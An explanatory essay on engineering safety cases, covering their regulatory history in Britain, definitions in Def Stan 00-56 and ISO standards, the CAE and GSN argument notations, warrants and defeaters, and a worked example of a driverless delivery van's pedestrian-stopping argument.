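# Safety cases as structured arguments, what standards require of them, and how flexible content affects assessment

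## What a safety case is and why regulators ask for one

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, and so do suppliers of military equipment, medical devices and cars. The method developed largely in Britain between the 1950s and the 1990s, and several developers of self-driving vehicles have since published outlines of their own safety cases. Someone who wants to build or run something dangerous writes the case for a reader who can refuse permission or will have to answer for the outcome.

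### Who has to show what, and to whom

Four roles recur across industries. The developer designs and builds the system. The operator runs it. An assessor, independent of the people who wrote the safety case, judges whether the case is good enough. A regulator has the legal power to permit the activity or stop it. One company can hold two roles, as when the developer of a self-driving taxi also runs the taxi service.

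The UK Ministry of Defence divides the work on a safety case among several parties. Under its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for teams that buy and support military equipment, a contractor often writes the case and keeps it up to date, while a named member of the buying team owns it. A "duty holder", usually in the command that will use the equipment, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The team may also appoint an independent safety auditor to review the work. The Defence Safety Authority, which the Ministry set up as an independent regulator, oversees them. Its sanctions range from a corrective action report to withdrawing the approvals the equipment needs to operate. The team keeps its own responsibility for safety even when it has taken expert advice and satisfied the regulator.

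These people have to agree on risk. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as a worked example. Too much insulin can push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low, too little lets it climb, and the device can also cause an infection. No designer can eliminate all of these risks, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

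British practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money or effort needed for the next measure would far outweigh the benefit. Under this test, the pump would need a cheap alarm that prevented several overdoses a year, but probably not a redesign that doubled its price to prevent a rare skin rash. According to *Defence Standard 00-56 Part 1*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the Ministry applies ALARP only to risks that it does not already judge unacceptable. If a military risk stays unacceptable after every practicable measure, the decision goes to two-star officers, who may still accept the risk in writing, for example because of overriding military necessity.

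Other acceptance criteria use a threshold or a comparison. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the American rule for airliners, under which a failure that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole service life of every aircraft of that type. For automated driving, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) reports growing interest in a "positive risk balance", which requires an automated vehicle to do better than human drivers in a statistical comparison. Both criteria give an assessor a figure to check, whereas under ALARP the assessor needs to know which further measures the developer considered and why the developer rejected them. Test results cannot supply that information but a written argument can, which probably helps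 explain why ALARP and the safety case developed in the same country.

### From detailed rules to a duty to argue

Industrial safety law began with specific requirements. The American Steamboat Act of 1852 required pressure tests and safety valves for boilers. After a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft at Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated, British law required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules can work well. Rushby cites British figures showing that boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths from 636 to 185, even though working pressures had risen steeply. But a rule written after an accident guards mainly against that accident and offers little help with a new kind of machine.

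The 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, led British nuclear engineers to begin writing safety cases for their designs, and legislation made this compulsory in 1965. A case at that time was essentially a narrative that described the plant and gave the reasons for its design.

The principle behind safety cases came from a British government committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open, and that effort should be proportionate to the risk. Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on these ideas. That year, an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people. The new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted regulations that would require hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety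 case. Before those regulations took effect, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive that drew on the British draft and required a "safety report" from such sites.

The offshore oil industry kept its older system, in which inspectors enforced a single set of rigid regulations on every installation, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). On 6 July 1988, fire and explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, proposed that the operator should keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the government accepted that conclusion in November 1990. The resulting regulations came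 into force on 31 May 1993, according to the HSE.

Hawkins attributes the safety case to the disasters at Windscale, Flixborough and Piper Alpha. That is broadly right, although Rushby says no recent disaster had prompted the Robens report. Flixborough and Piper Alpha gave governments a reason to extend the report's principle to industries that had not yet adopted it. Rushby also reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the introduction of safety cases. However, *The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, a conference paper from BP, describes new regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response from the same period, so we can't tell from the accident figures how much each contributed to the fall.

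Regulation in the North Sea changed from prescriptive to goal-based. A prescriptive standard specifies the methods a developer must use or the evidence they must produce, while a goal-based standard specifies what the developer must show and lets them choose how. One objection to prescriptive rules, as the trade magazine Offshore Engineer puts it, is that an operator can satisfy the letter of the regulations and then stop. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra are more favourable to prescription in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. They think compliance with accepted practice works well in a stable field with long experience behind it, while goals suit technologies that change quickly.

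Goal-based regulation also has a drawback. Rushby worries most that a custom-made safety case may have very few critical readers, perhaps only its developers and the certifying body, whereas a professional community examines a shared guideline. He therefore recommends that most developers start from templates that the community has already scrutinised. In practice, regulation also mixes the two approaches. The UK Ministry of Defence reminds its teams that legislation contains absolute requirements as well as risk-based ones, so a safety case has to do more than show that every risk is ALARP.

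The early cases lacked an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose safety functions, including emergency shutdown, relied more heavily on computers. Engineers found no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative safety case. Rushby writes that they solved this by requiring such an argument.

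### The defence definition, phrase by phrase

That requirement is now the core of the best-known definition, which comes from Def Stan 00-56, the British military standard for system safety. In the current issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the definition calls for a "structured argument" with a "body of evidence" behind it. Together they have to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that the system is safe, though only for "a given application in a given environment".

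Without an argument, a developer could hand over a stack of test reports, analyses and certificates and leave the reader to work out why they show that the system is safe. Structure addresses a milder problem, where the argument exists but is hard to extract. Rushby quotes Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 and often found a convincing argument, but only after annotating and cross-referencing every case. In a structured argument, each claim rests on lower claims or on evidence, so a sceptical reader can go straight to the step that looks weak.

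Without evidence, a safety case would be only assertion. The Ministry accepts historical records and expert judgement as evidence, as well as tests and analysis.

"Compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid" are separate tests, and a case can pass two of them and fail the third. A compelling case persuades a reader who had reason to doubt. A comprehensible one suits the person who has to decide, with a concise summary for the official who approves it and technical detail for a regulator. The Ministry's requirement that a case be comprehensible excludes a correct argument spread over thousands of pages that nobody could follow, and the requirement that it be valid excludes one that relies only on good rhetoric. Hawkins recalls the Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that its safety case had "missed the key dangers", a flaw that better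 writing could not have fixed.

Safety arguments are inductive, so good evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it. Testers cannot try every path through even a moderately large program, and nobody has complete knowledge of the environment in which a system will run. A safety case therefore cannot be "valid" in the strict logical sense, which requires that true premises make the conclusion certain. Rushby adds that the standards give little guidance on how to judge whether a case is compelling, comprehensible or valid, so the judgment depends heavily on the assessor.

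The phrase "given application" limits the claim to a particular use. Without it, a maker could test a product for one purpose and sell it for another. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. He defines the pump as the device in the design document, as the maker ships it to wholesalers, and routine use as use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. A hospital that put a different drug through the same pump would have no safety case for doing so.

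The "given environment" does the same for surroundings. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can call a component safe in isolation, because its safety depends on where it operates. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry quotes Issue 6 of the standard, which uses "operating environment", while the Ministry's 2024 procedure uses only "environment". The shorter form fits better with the Ministry's requirement that a case cover the entire life of a system, including disposal.

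An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within a defined set of conditions. Its developers describe those conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, in an operational design domain (ODD). A shuttle's ODD might be mapped city streets, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Its safety case would then cover only those conditions, and the claim that "the shuttle is safe" would be too vague to test without them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) therefore places the ODD among the documents that give the top claim its context.

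An ODD bounds the environment without describing everything inside it. Loba and colleagues call traffic an "open context" because it is too complex and changeable for a developer to specify fully at design time. For example, a child in a carnival costume can step out on a mapped street in daylight, which is within the shuttle's ODD. The boundary also needs enforcing. When a military team puts equipment into use with limitations, the Ministry expects it to consider how it will make people comply with them. The shuttle's developer faces the same problem, since either the vehicle or a remote operator has to detect when snow begins to fall.

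### What other definitions let a developer leave out

Adelard, the safety consultancy where Bishop and colleagues work, reverses the roles of argument and evidence in its definition. It defines a safety case as a "documented body of evidence" that provides "a convincing and ..." that a system is "adequately safe" for a given application and environment. Read literally, this would let a developer submit a large archive of evidence and contend that the argument is implicit in it, because the definition doesn't require the argument to be structured or comprehensible. Adelard's own method would not permit this, because it sets out claims, arguments and evidence separately, but a developer could adopt the definition without the method.

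The Ministry's definition uses only the word "safe", so a developer could satisfy it without stating how safe the system is. Adelard's "adequately safe" at least implies a threshold. Loba and colleagues would go further and make the top claim the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, defines safety. Members of the public may hear "safe" as a promise of zero risk, which no developer can keep.

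ISO 26262 defines a safety case, in the wording that Cieslik and colleagues quote, as an argument "that the safety requirements for an item are complete and satisfied", with evidence "compiled from work products of the safety activities during development". An item is a vehicle system or function, and a work product is a document or record that the standard requires a development activity to produce. The quoted wording goes back to the 2011 edition, and the current vocabulary is ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018). This definition appeals to assessors because a missing work product is easy to spot.

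A developer could follow this wording and still leave out a good deal. The definition does not mention the intended use or the environment, and it stops at the end of development, so the case need not cover what happens on the road afterwards. Because the standard is about faults, the case could also omit harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun. (A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that problem.) The definition also goes too far in requiring the developer to show that the requirements are complete. Loba and colleagues argue that gaps in knowledge make an incomplete specification inevitable in open traffic, and if they are right, no ADS developer can honestly claim completeness.

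Loba and colleagues start from a broader term, the assurance case. They take their definition from clause 3.1.1 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which describes an "auditable artifact" that provides "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on "tangible evidence" in a given context. The word "auditable" is useful because it means that an outsider can check the work. The claim can be about any property, such as security or reliability, and a safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. The standard leaves the choice of top claim open and sets no requirements on the quality of the contents. A developer could therefore conform fully by arguing that the braking software meets its specification, without ever arguing that the vehicle is safe.

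The word "sound" also causes difficulty, because the committee defines a sound argument in a note as a valid one whose premises are all true. By that definition, a single wrong test report would mean that the document was no longer an assurance case. A few pages later, the committee says that an argument should establish its claims only to specified levels of validity and confidence, which is a much more modest aim. The companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", which is closer to what engineers can deliver.

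The Ministry's definition is the most restrictive of the four for developers because it names the argument, the evidence, the use and the environment. Its weakness is that it doesn't explain "safe", so each project has to define the word with an acceptance criterion.

### The case and the documents around it

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report, although people in the field often use "safety case" to mean a document. The safety case is the whole argument with all of its evidence, some of which may be in a contractor's files, and it changes for as long as the system exists. A safety case report summarises the case at one moment, typically before a milestone such as user trials, production or entry into service. The Ministry states that officials can approve only the report, not the body of evidence itself, so a signature always refers to a summary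 from a particular date. An approved report can therefore become out of date if the equipment or its use changes.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 defines the report more strictly, as the claim and a complete index of the argument and evidence, from which a reader could assemble the entire case. An assessor can use an index to find the underlying material, but has to trust that whoever wrote a summary chose its contents fairly. The committee behind the standard accepts that a small system may not need a report. Safety cases themselves range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence.

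The hazard log is easy to confuse with the safety case. It is a running list of the known hazards, the measures against each one and the actions still outstanding. Hawkins's pump argument covers the "identified credible hazards", which he defines as those in the log, so the argument can be no more complete than the log. If nobody wrote down that a visitor might lean on the dose button, the argument will not cover that hazard.

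A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe the harm from a hazard would be, and compares the result with the acceptance criterion. For example, it might estimate one serious overdose per million hours of use. The safety case must justify that estimate, show that the pump on sale matches the one the engineers analysed, and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable when taken together. The hazard log and the risk assessments are parts of the safety case, but a developer who submits only those has left out the argument.

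The Ministry accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case. The report must then identify the shortfall and state clearly that the system is not adequately safe, and the duty holder decides whether to use it anyway. The Ministry wants its teams to reach such a conclusion early, before they spend too much on a design that will never be safe enough.

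## How the argument joins claims to evidence

No single test can show that an insulin pump is adequately safe, but engineers can test whether an alarm sounds when the pump delivers too much insulin. The argument in a safety case connects such evidence to the broad claim that the pump is safe enough. Its author splits that claim into narrower ones, and splits those again, until some evidence bears directly on each.

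### Splitting the top claim

A claim has to be a statement that is either true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. "Alarm testing" is only a topic, so no evidence could support or contradict it.

Hawkins splits claims with a six-step method that Tim Kelly developed at the University of York. The safety case author states the claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it and sets out what that strategy depends on. Carrying out the strategy produces lower claims, and the author repeats the steps for each one. When a claim is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support it directly, the author takes the sixth step and cites that evidence. For the pump, Hawkins makes a separate claim about each credible hazard. He wants the author to pause after every round and look for ways the new claims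 could fail, because the split is still only a proposal.

An author can also split a claim by component, function, environment, operating mode or phase of life. Whatever the basis, the lower claims must together establish the upper one. Rushby gives the example of a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds. If its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the claim holds as long as the links between them add no more than 1 millisecond. Safety rarely follows from the parts so directly. An aircraft with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings is not necessarily safe, so an author who splits the claim that way must explain why the parts are enough.

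*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows five kinds of step in an argument. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, as when Hawkins turns "adequately safe" into "every risk is as low as reasonably practicable". Calculation derives a claim from others by arithmetic or formal proof. Substitution transfers a claim about one thing to another that is similar enough, for example from a computer model to the real machine. Evidence incorporation links the lowest claims to the evidence.

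### Two notations: CAE and GSN

Authors can write the argument as prose, but readers easily lose track of it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) reproduces a paragraph from a real industrial safety case. The paragraph has such dense cross-references that the reader can hardly tell what it claims. British work on this problem produced two diagram notations: Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York.

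| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that needs support | Claim | Goal | The pump adequately controls the risk of an overdose |
| The approach that links it to lower claims | Argument | Strategy | Consider each cause of an overdose in turn |
| A reference to a test, analysis or record | Evidence | Solution | Report on the overdose alarm tests |
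| A definition or limit of scope | Text inside the claim | Context | "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide |
| A statement the author leaves unsupported | Usually a side claim | Assumption | Somebody is near enough to hear the alarm |
| A reason for a choice | Text inside the argument | Justification | The list of causes comes from an established failure analysis |

Inge, Gardner and Brooking, in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, identify context, assumptions, justifications and strategies as GSN's additions to CAE. The strategy does much the same job as CAE's argument element, so the main gain is that the other three get their own symbols and become harder to overlook. The rules for them are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A context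 or an assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to its own element. GSN also uses different arrows for support and context. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed, so a reader can see where the argument is unfinished.

Both notations let an author connect a claim to lower claims without explaining the step. Adelard allows this where the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different explanations without noticing that they disagree. He has a similar worry about GSN's context element. A context that reads "control system definition", attached to the goal "the control system is acceptably safe", could be just a definition of a term, which needs no evidence, or a claim that the system in service matches its definition,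 which does.

Kelly reports that companies using GSN understood their arguments better and agreed on them faster, but he helped to develop the notation and gives no measurements. The working group states that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

### Warrants and inductive support

Both notations borrow from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue about practical matters. Rushby repeats one of Toulmin's examples: Peterson is a Swede, and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. The fact about Peterson is the data, or evidence, and the conclusion is the claim. The generalisation about Swedes is the warrant, the reason the data bear on the claim. "Almost certainly" is a qualifier, which indicates how certain the conclusion is. Toulmin's scheme also includes backing,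 such as a census that supports the warrant, and rebuttals, which are exceptions, such as Peterson having Italian parents.

In conversation, people usually leave the warrant out. Someone says that Peterson is Swedish and so won't be Catholic, and the listener supplies the warrant that Swedes are rarely Catholic. Engineers do the same when they say that the vehicle will stop because its brakes passed their test, leaving out the warrant that the test conditions resembled those on the road.

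The argument about Peterson is inductive, because both premises can be true and the conclusion false if he is one of the few Catholic Swedes. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, since engineers observe some cases and make a claim about all future ones. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, writes that successful tests mean the system works "unless tests missed important conditions".

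Specialists disagree about how much of an argument may be inductive. Hawkins regards Toulmin's scheme as a sufficient foundation for safety cases. Rushby thinks the scheme's influence on the field is unfortunate, and wants every step between claims to be deductive, so that uncertainty enters only where evidence supports the lowest claims. He reasons that an inductive step between claims must be missing some condition that would make the conclusion follow. The author should add that condition as a claim if they know it, and cannot estimate how much it matters if they don't.

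Rushby discusses an obvious objection, that an author can never be sure of having listed every condition. Even the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature holds only if nobody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions has no natural end. Rushby accepts this but thinks a definite commitment ("this is where we make our stand") is better, because reviewers have nothing to attack in an admission that other conditions may exist. His advice seems sound for someone writing a safety case because it states warrants explicitly as claims, though it can't make the overall case deductive and he does not say that it can.

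### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In Goodenough's main example, the claim is that some software is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is that a tool scanned the code without running it and found no errors. A rebutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim itself, such as a coding error still in the program. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the engineers scanned only part of the code or set the tool up wrongly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. No such tool can find a mistake in the requirements, so even a perfect scan that finds no errors does not show that the software is reliable.

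Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because nothing in the evidence is wrong. They are in effect objections to a warrant, and an author who never wrote the warrant down has little reason to think of them.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe how an unresolved defeater affects the rest of a case. Whatever it challenges counts as unsupported. Because a higher claim counts as true only if all the claims directly below it do, every claim above that point is also unsupported, including the top claim, and the case remains incomplete. The case's author must then investigate. If the defeater turns out to be a false alarm, the author records why and keeps this explanation in the case for later readers with the same doubt. If it is correct, the author must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a residual risk too small to matter.

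In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and seldom record the reasoning behind them. In one of their examples, unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. They propose a standard card that records who raised a defeater, when and why they raised it, which part of the system it affects, and how the developer dealt with it. They have tried the card on two systems but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers.

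### A delivery van that has to stop for pedestrians

A hypothetical driverless delivery van operates in one town district, day and night, at up to 40 km/h. Its safety case needs a claim that the van stops for pedestrians. Without limits, that claim is false, because no vehicle can stop for someone who steps out one metre ahead. The developer therefore limits the claim to pedestrians who step into the van's lane at least 25 metres away. The safety case needs separate claims about when the van slows down to cover people who appear closer, for example from between parked cars.

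The context defines the terms. "The van" is one model with one software version, carrying up to 800 kg. "The district" is the set of streets on a particular map. "Pedestrian" includes children and wheelchair users. The operational design domain covers dry and wet roads but excludes snow and fog. The developer also assumes that the street lights work at night.

| Claim | Support | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
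| C1. The van stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps into its lane 25 m or more ahead | C2, C3 and C4 | At 40 km/h the van travels 5.6 m in half a second. Adding 14 m for braking gives 19.6 m, which is less than 25 m |
| C2. The van commands braking within 0.5 seconds of the pedestrian's step | C2a (by day) and C2b (by night) | Day and night cover all operating hours, with dusk and dawn counted as night |
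| C2a. It does so by day | E1. In 400 daytime runs on a test track with moving dummies, the slowest response took 0.41 seconds | To the cameras, the dummies and the track are close enough to the people and streets of the district |
| C2b. It does so by night | E2. In 20,000 simulated night-time encounters, the slowest response took 0.46 seconds | The simulator's images match what the van's real cameras record at night |
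| C3. From 40 km/h, the van stops within 14 m of the braking command | E3. In 60 stops on wet asphalt with a full load, the longest took 13.2 m | No street in the district is more slippery than the test surface |
| C4. The van does not exceed 40 km/h | E4. The speed limiter held on the district's steepest street with a full load | No other street puts more strain on the limiter |

The warrant for C1 is arithmetic, so that step is deductive, meaning that C1 must be true if C2, C3 and C4 are true. The four warrants beside the evidence are inductive. Sixty stops within 14 metres make it likely, but not certain, that the next one will be too.

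C2b loses its warrant if nobody has compared the simulator's night images with recordings from the real cameras. E2 is still true, because the software did respond within 0.46 seconds in all 20,000 encounters, but it is now evidence only about the simulator, not the van. C2b has no other evidence, so it becomes unsupported. C2 needs both C2a and C2b, so it becomes unsupported too, as do C1 and any claim about the whole van's safety that depends on C1. The daytime tests, the braking tests and the speed limiter are unaffected. Running another million simulated encounters would not help, because they would lack the same warrant.

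C1 could still be true without this support, because the van may stop well at night, but the developer has no grounds for claiming that it does. The evidence still supports the smaller claim that the van stops for pedestrians by day, so the developer could limit the operational design domain to daytime and launch a service on that basis.

The developer could restore the night-time claim by driving the van through the district after dark, rebuilding the same scenes in the simulator and comparing the two sets of images. Toulmin would call this backing. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls for this kind of work wherever the conditions behind the evidence differ from those in the claim. Night-time runs on the test track would be another solution, which would replace the simulator evidence and remove the need for the warrant.

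Suppose instead that the comparison shows the real images are grainier, and the van needs 1.1 seconds to respond to a person in a dark coat. It would travel 12.2 metres before braking and up to 14 metres while braking, or up to 26.2 metres in total. The developer could no longer claim that the van stops in time, and would have to change the van or its limits. At 30 km/h, the van would travel only 9.2 metres before braking. Even if it still needed the full 14 metres to brake, it would stop within 23.2 metres, so the developer could keep the claim by lowering the speed limit at night.

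### A binder, a certificate and a mileage record

Developers sometimes offer an assessor something that looks like a safety case but does not meet the Ministry of Defence's definition.

If the van's developer handed over a binder of only the reports behind E1 to E4, with every test passed, the evidence would be good, but the binder would contain no claims, context or warrants. Kelly describes such evidence as "unexplained". He also points out that a company can own a document called the Safety Case, with all the usual headings, and still have no safety case.

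The developer could turn the binder into a safety case by working upwards, a route described in the working group's GSN standard. The developer would state what each report shows, group those statements under higher claims, add the strategy and context, and then check the whole structure from the top down. The last check matters most here, because somebody writing out the warrant for C2b would notice that the night-time driving test, recorded in the binder as a pass, used no real camera.

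A certificate of compliance is a harder case because it rests on an argument. Kelly calls prescriptive requirements a third party's high-level safety argument, in which meeting the requirements implies some degree of safety. The certificate shows that the product meets the requirements, but usually not why meeting them makes it safe or whether the committee that wrote them had this kind of product in mind. Rushby gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs without explaining how meeting them makes the software safe. Yet he reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which the guidelines do not cover. A certificate can therefore be strong evidence when the standard has a long record with similar products.

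For simple, low-risk naval equipment, Inge and colleagues would accept a short argument that relies largely on certificates. They want a qualified person to declare that the chosen standards suit the application, which supplies the missing warrant. They also want evidence about hazards, user instructions and supplier management. A certificate for the van's brakes could support C3 only if the developer showed that it applied to a fully loaded van on wet streets. It would not support C2, because a brake standard does not cover whether the cameras detect people.

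Finally, suppose the developer reports that the van has driven 200,000 kilometres without an accident. This evidence has the advantage of coming from real streets, but the record doesn't include the driving conditions or any reason to expect future driving to be similar. The van may have driven mostly by day, or on roads with few people. If a human safety driver was on board, the record reflects how the van and driver performed together. If the developer has since replaced the software, the record applies only to the earlier version.

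To build a safety case on the van's driving record, the developer would first need a claim that the record could support, such as a maximum accident rate in the district. The logs would have to show where and when the van drove, which software it used, how often a pedestrian stepped out ahead of it and how often the safety driver took over. The warrant would be that future driving will resemble past driving in all these respects. The number of kilometres needed has to be worked out statistically, and it is very large for rare accidents. Most developers would therefore do better to use the record alongside an argument like the one for C1.

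### Letting one argument rest on another

The van's developer probably buys its brakes from a supplier with its own engineers, tests and perhaps trade secrets, so copying the supplier's whole argument into the van's safety case would be impractical. The problem is far worse on a warship. Inge and colleagues note that a ship's operator cannot realistically sign off a separate safety case for every component.

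GSN lets writers divide an argument into modules. Each module has a published interface, which lists the claims it supports, the claims that need support from elsewhere, and their context and assumptions. Another module can use a published claim through an "away goal", which repeats the claim and names the module that contains the argument for it.

A contract records how a claim in one module supports a claim in another, and why their contexts agree. Suppose the brake supplier's module claims that the van stops within 14 metres from 40 km/h on wet asphalt, which is worded almost identically to C3. If the supplier assumed a load of 500 kg, the contract fails, because the developer's context allows 800 kg. If the developer later changes supplier, its engineers can check the new brakes against the contract and leave the rest of the argument unchanged, as long as C3 still holds.

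A module can also hold the reasons for trusting a piece of evidence. Hawkins separates the risk argument, which deals only with hazards and their control, from confidence arguments about, for example, test quality or staff competence. He says that mixing the two produces long, rambling cases that obscure the risk. The comparison between simulated and real night images could be a confidence argument, linked to the point where E2 supports C2b.

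In 2015, Rushby was not convinced that GSN's modules were rigorous enough. The people who write a claim and the people who use it must understand it in the same way, and he found neither precise rules nor software checks to ensure this. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard partly addresses this objection by requiring an interface to include all the context and assumptions that affect each published claim. People still have to judge whether two sets of assumptions are compatible.

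Contracts between modules do not cover everything that can go wrong between the parts. Inge and colleagues stress that safe components do not guarantee a safe platform, and that the platform's safety case must also argue that its components work together without interfering with each other. In the van, hard braking might tip the nose down enough for the cameras to lose sight of the pedestrian, and the software might then release the brakes. The van could hit someone even if the claims about the cameras and the brakes were both true. The developer would also need to claim that the van keeps braking until it has stopped, and to test this on the complete vehicle.

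## Standards that require an argument and leave the evidence open

CAE and GSN are ways of setting out an argument. They do not specify how much evidence is enough, which topics a safety case must cover or how long it should be. A standard can specify these in advance, but British defence standards leave most of them to each project. A contractor must argue that its equipment is safe, and it negotiates the format, the methods and the depth of the analysis with the Ministry of Defence.

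### From required proofs to an open argument

The Ministry began with much firmer rules. In 1989, its draft software standard, Def Stan 00-55, called for mathematical proof that a program met its specification and for statistical testing, in which engineers estimate a failure rate from a large sample of realistic inputs. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, link the draft to defects in systems already in operation and to cuts in the Ministry's scientific staff. People soon tried to classify systems as not safety-critical, which would have put them outside the standard. Partly in response, the Ministry added Def Stan 00-56, a standard for whole systems, in 1991.

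The full version of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), was the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. Bloomfield and Bishop call this a radical departure. It gave suppliers some freedom in how they justified their software, which mattered because industry had commented heavily on the earlier version. (Both men work at Adelard, which drafted the safety case requirements, so they are not neutral about the result.)

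The 1997 standard still ranked evidence, usually preferring deterministic evidence, such as a proof, to statistical evidence, numbers to qualitative judgements, and direct evidence to indirect. It also encouraged arguments with several "legs", so that if a proof turned out to be flawed, a separate set of tests would still support the claim. It gave software an integrity level, which set the required rigour according to how serious and likely the harm from a failure was. The committee could say what the most critical software needed (everything) and what the least critical needed (a minimum of good practice), but Bloomfield and Bishop think its rules for the levels in between owed more to the drafting process than to science.

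In 2004 the Ministry merged 00-55 into Issue 3 of 00-56 and dropped the software integrity levels. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes Issue 3 as a move away from mandatory processes towards safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the Ministry's procurement organisation, DE&S, later announced a new, separate interim 00-55 for "programmable elements", which include software and complex electronics.

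### What Def Stan 00-56 requires now

The UK Ministry of Defence published Issue 8 of Part 1, the issue now in force, on 14 October 2023. The main change was to replace "should" with "shall" in the requirements, to avoid commercial ambiguity. Part 2, published the same day, is guidance and includes a matrix that marks each clause of Part 1 as mandatory, tailorable or partly tailorable. Tailoring a clause means replacing, relaxing, waiving or adding to it for a particular contract.

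| What the contractor must do | Status in the matrix | What the project still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Draw evidence from the "information set", meaning all the data from design and analysis | Mandatory | What the set contains |
| Support its claims that the safety requirements are right and that the product meets them | Mandatory | Which tests and analyses to use |
| Provide evidence of compliance with relevant laws, standards and policy | Mandatory | Which standards apply |
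| Identify how to address any remaining shortfalls | Mandatory | Which remedy is good enough |
| Provide "objective evidence" where practicable | Tailorable | When expert judgement will do |
| Provide "diverse evidence", so that one error does not compromise the whole argument | Tailorable | How many independent sources each claim needs |
| Demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy" | Tailorable | What would demonstrate this |
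| Justify the methods of analysis | Tailorable | The methods themselves |

The requirements that most directly affect the strength of the evidence are therefore the ones open to negotiation. However, only the UK Ministry of Defence can tailor the standard. A contractor may propose changes, but has to show that removing a requirement would harm neither safety nor the evidence for it. Even a mandatory clause can change for a robust reason, such as a conflict with military aircraft regulations.

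In an older issue of the standard, from 2007, the UK Ministry of Defence required the "quantity and quality of the evidence" to be in proportion to the system's potential risk (the risk before any protective measures), its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. The safety case clauses of Issue 8 contain no such sentence, so a contractor who wants to know how much evidence to produce has to look in the guidance or ask.

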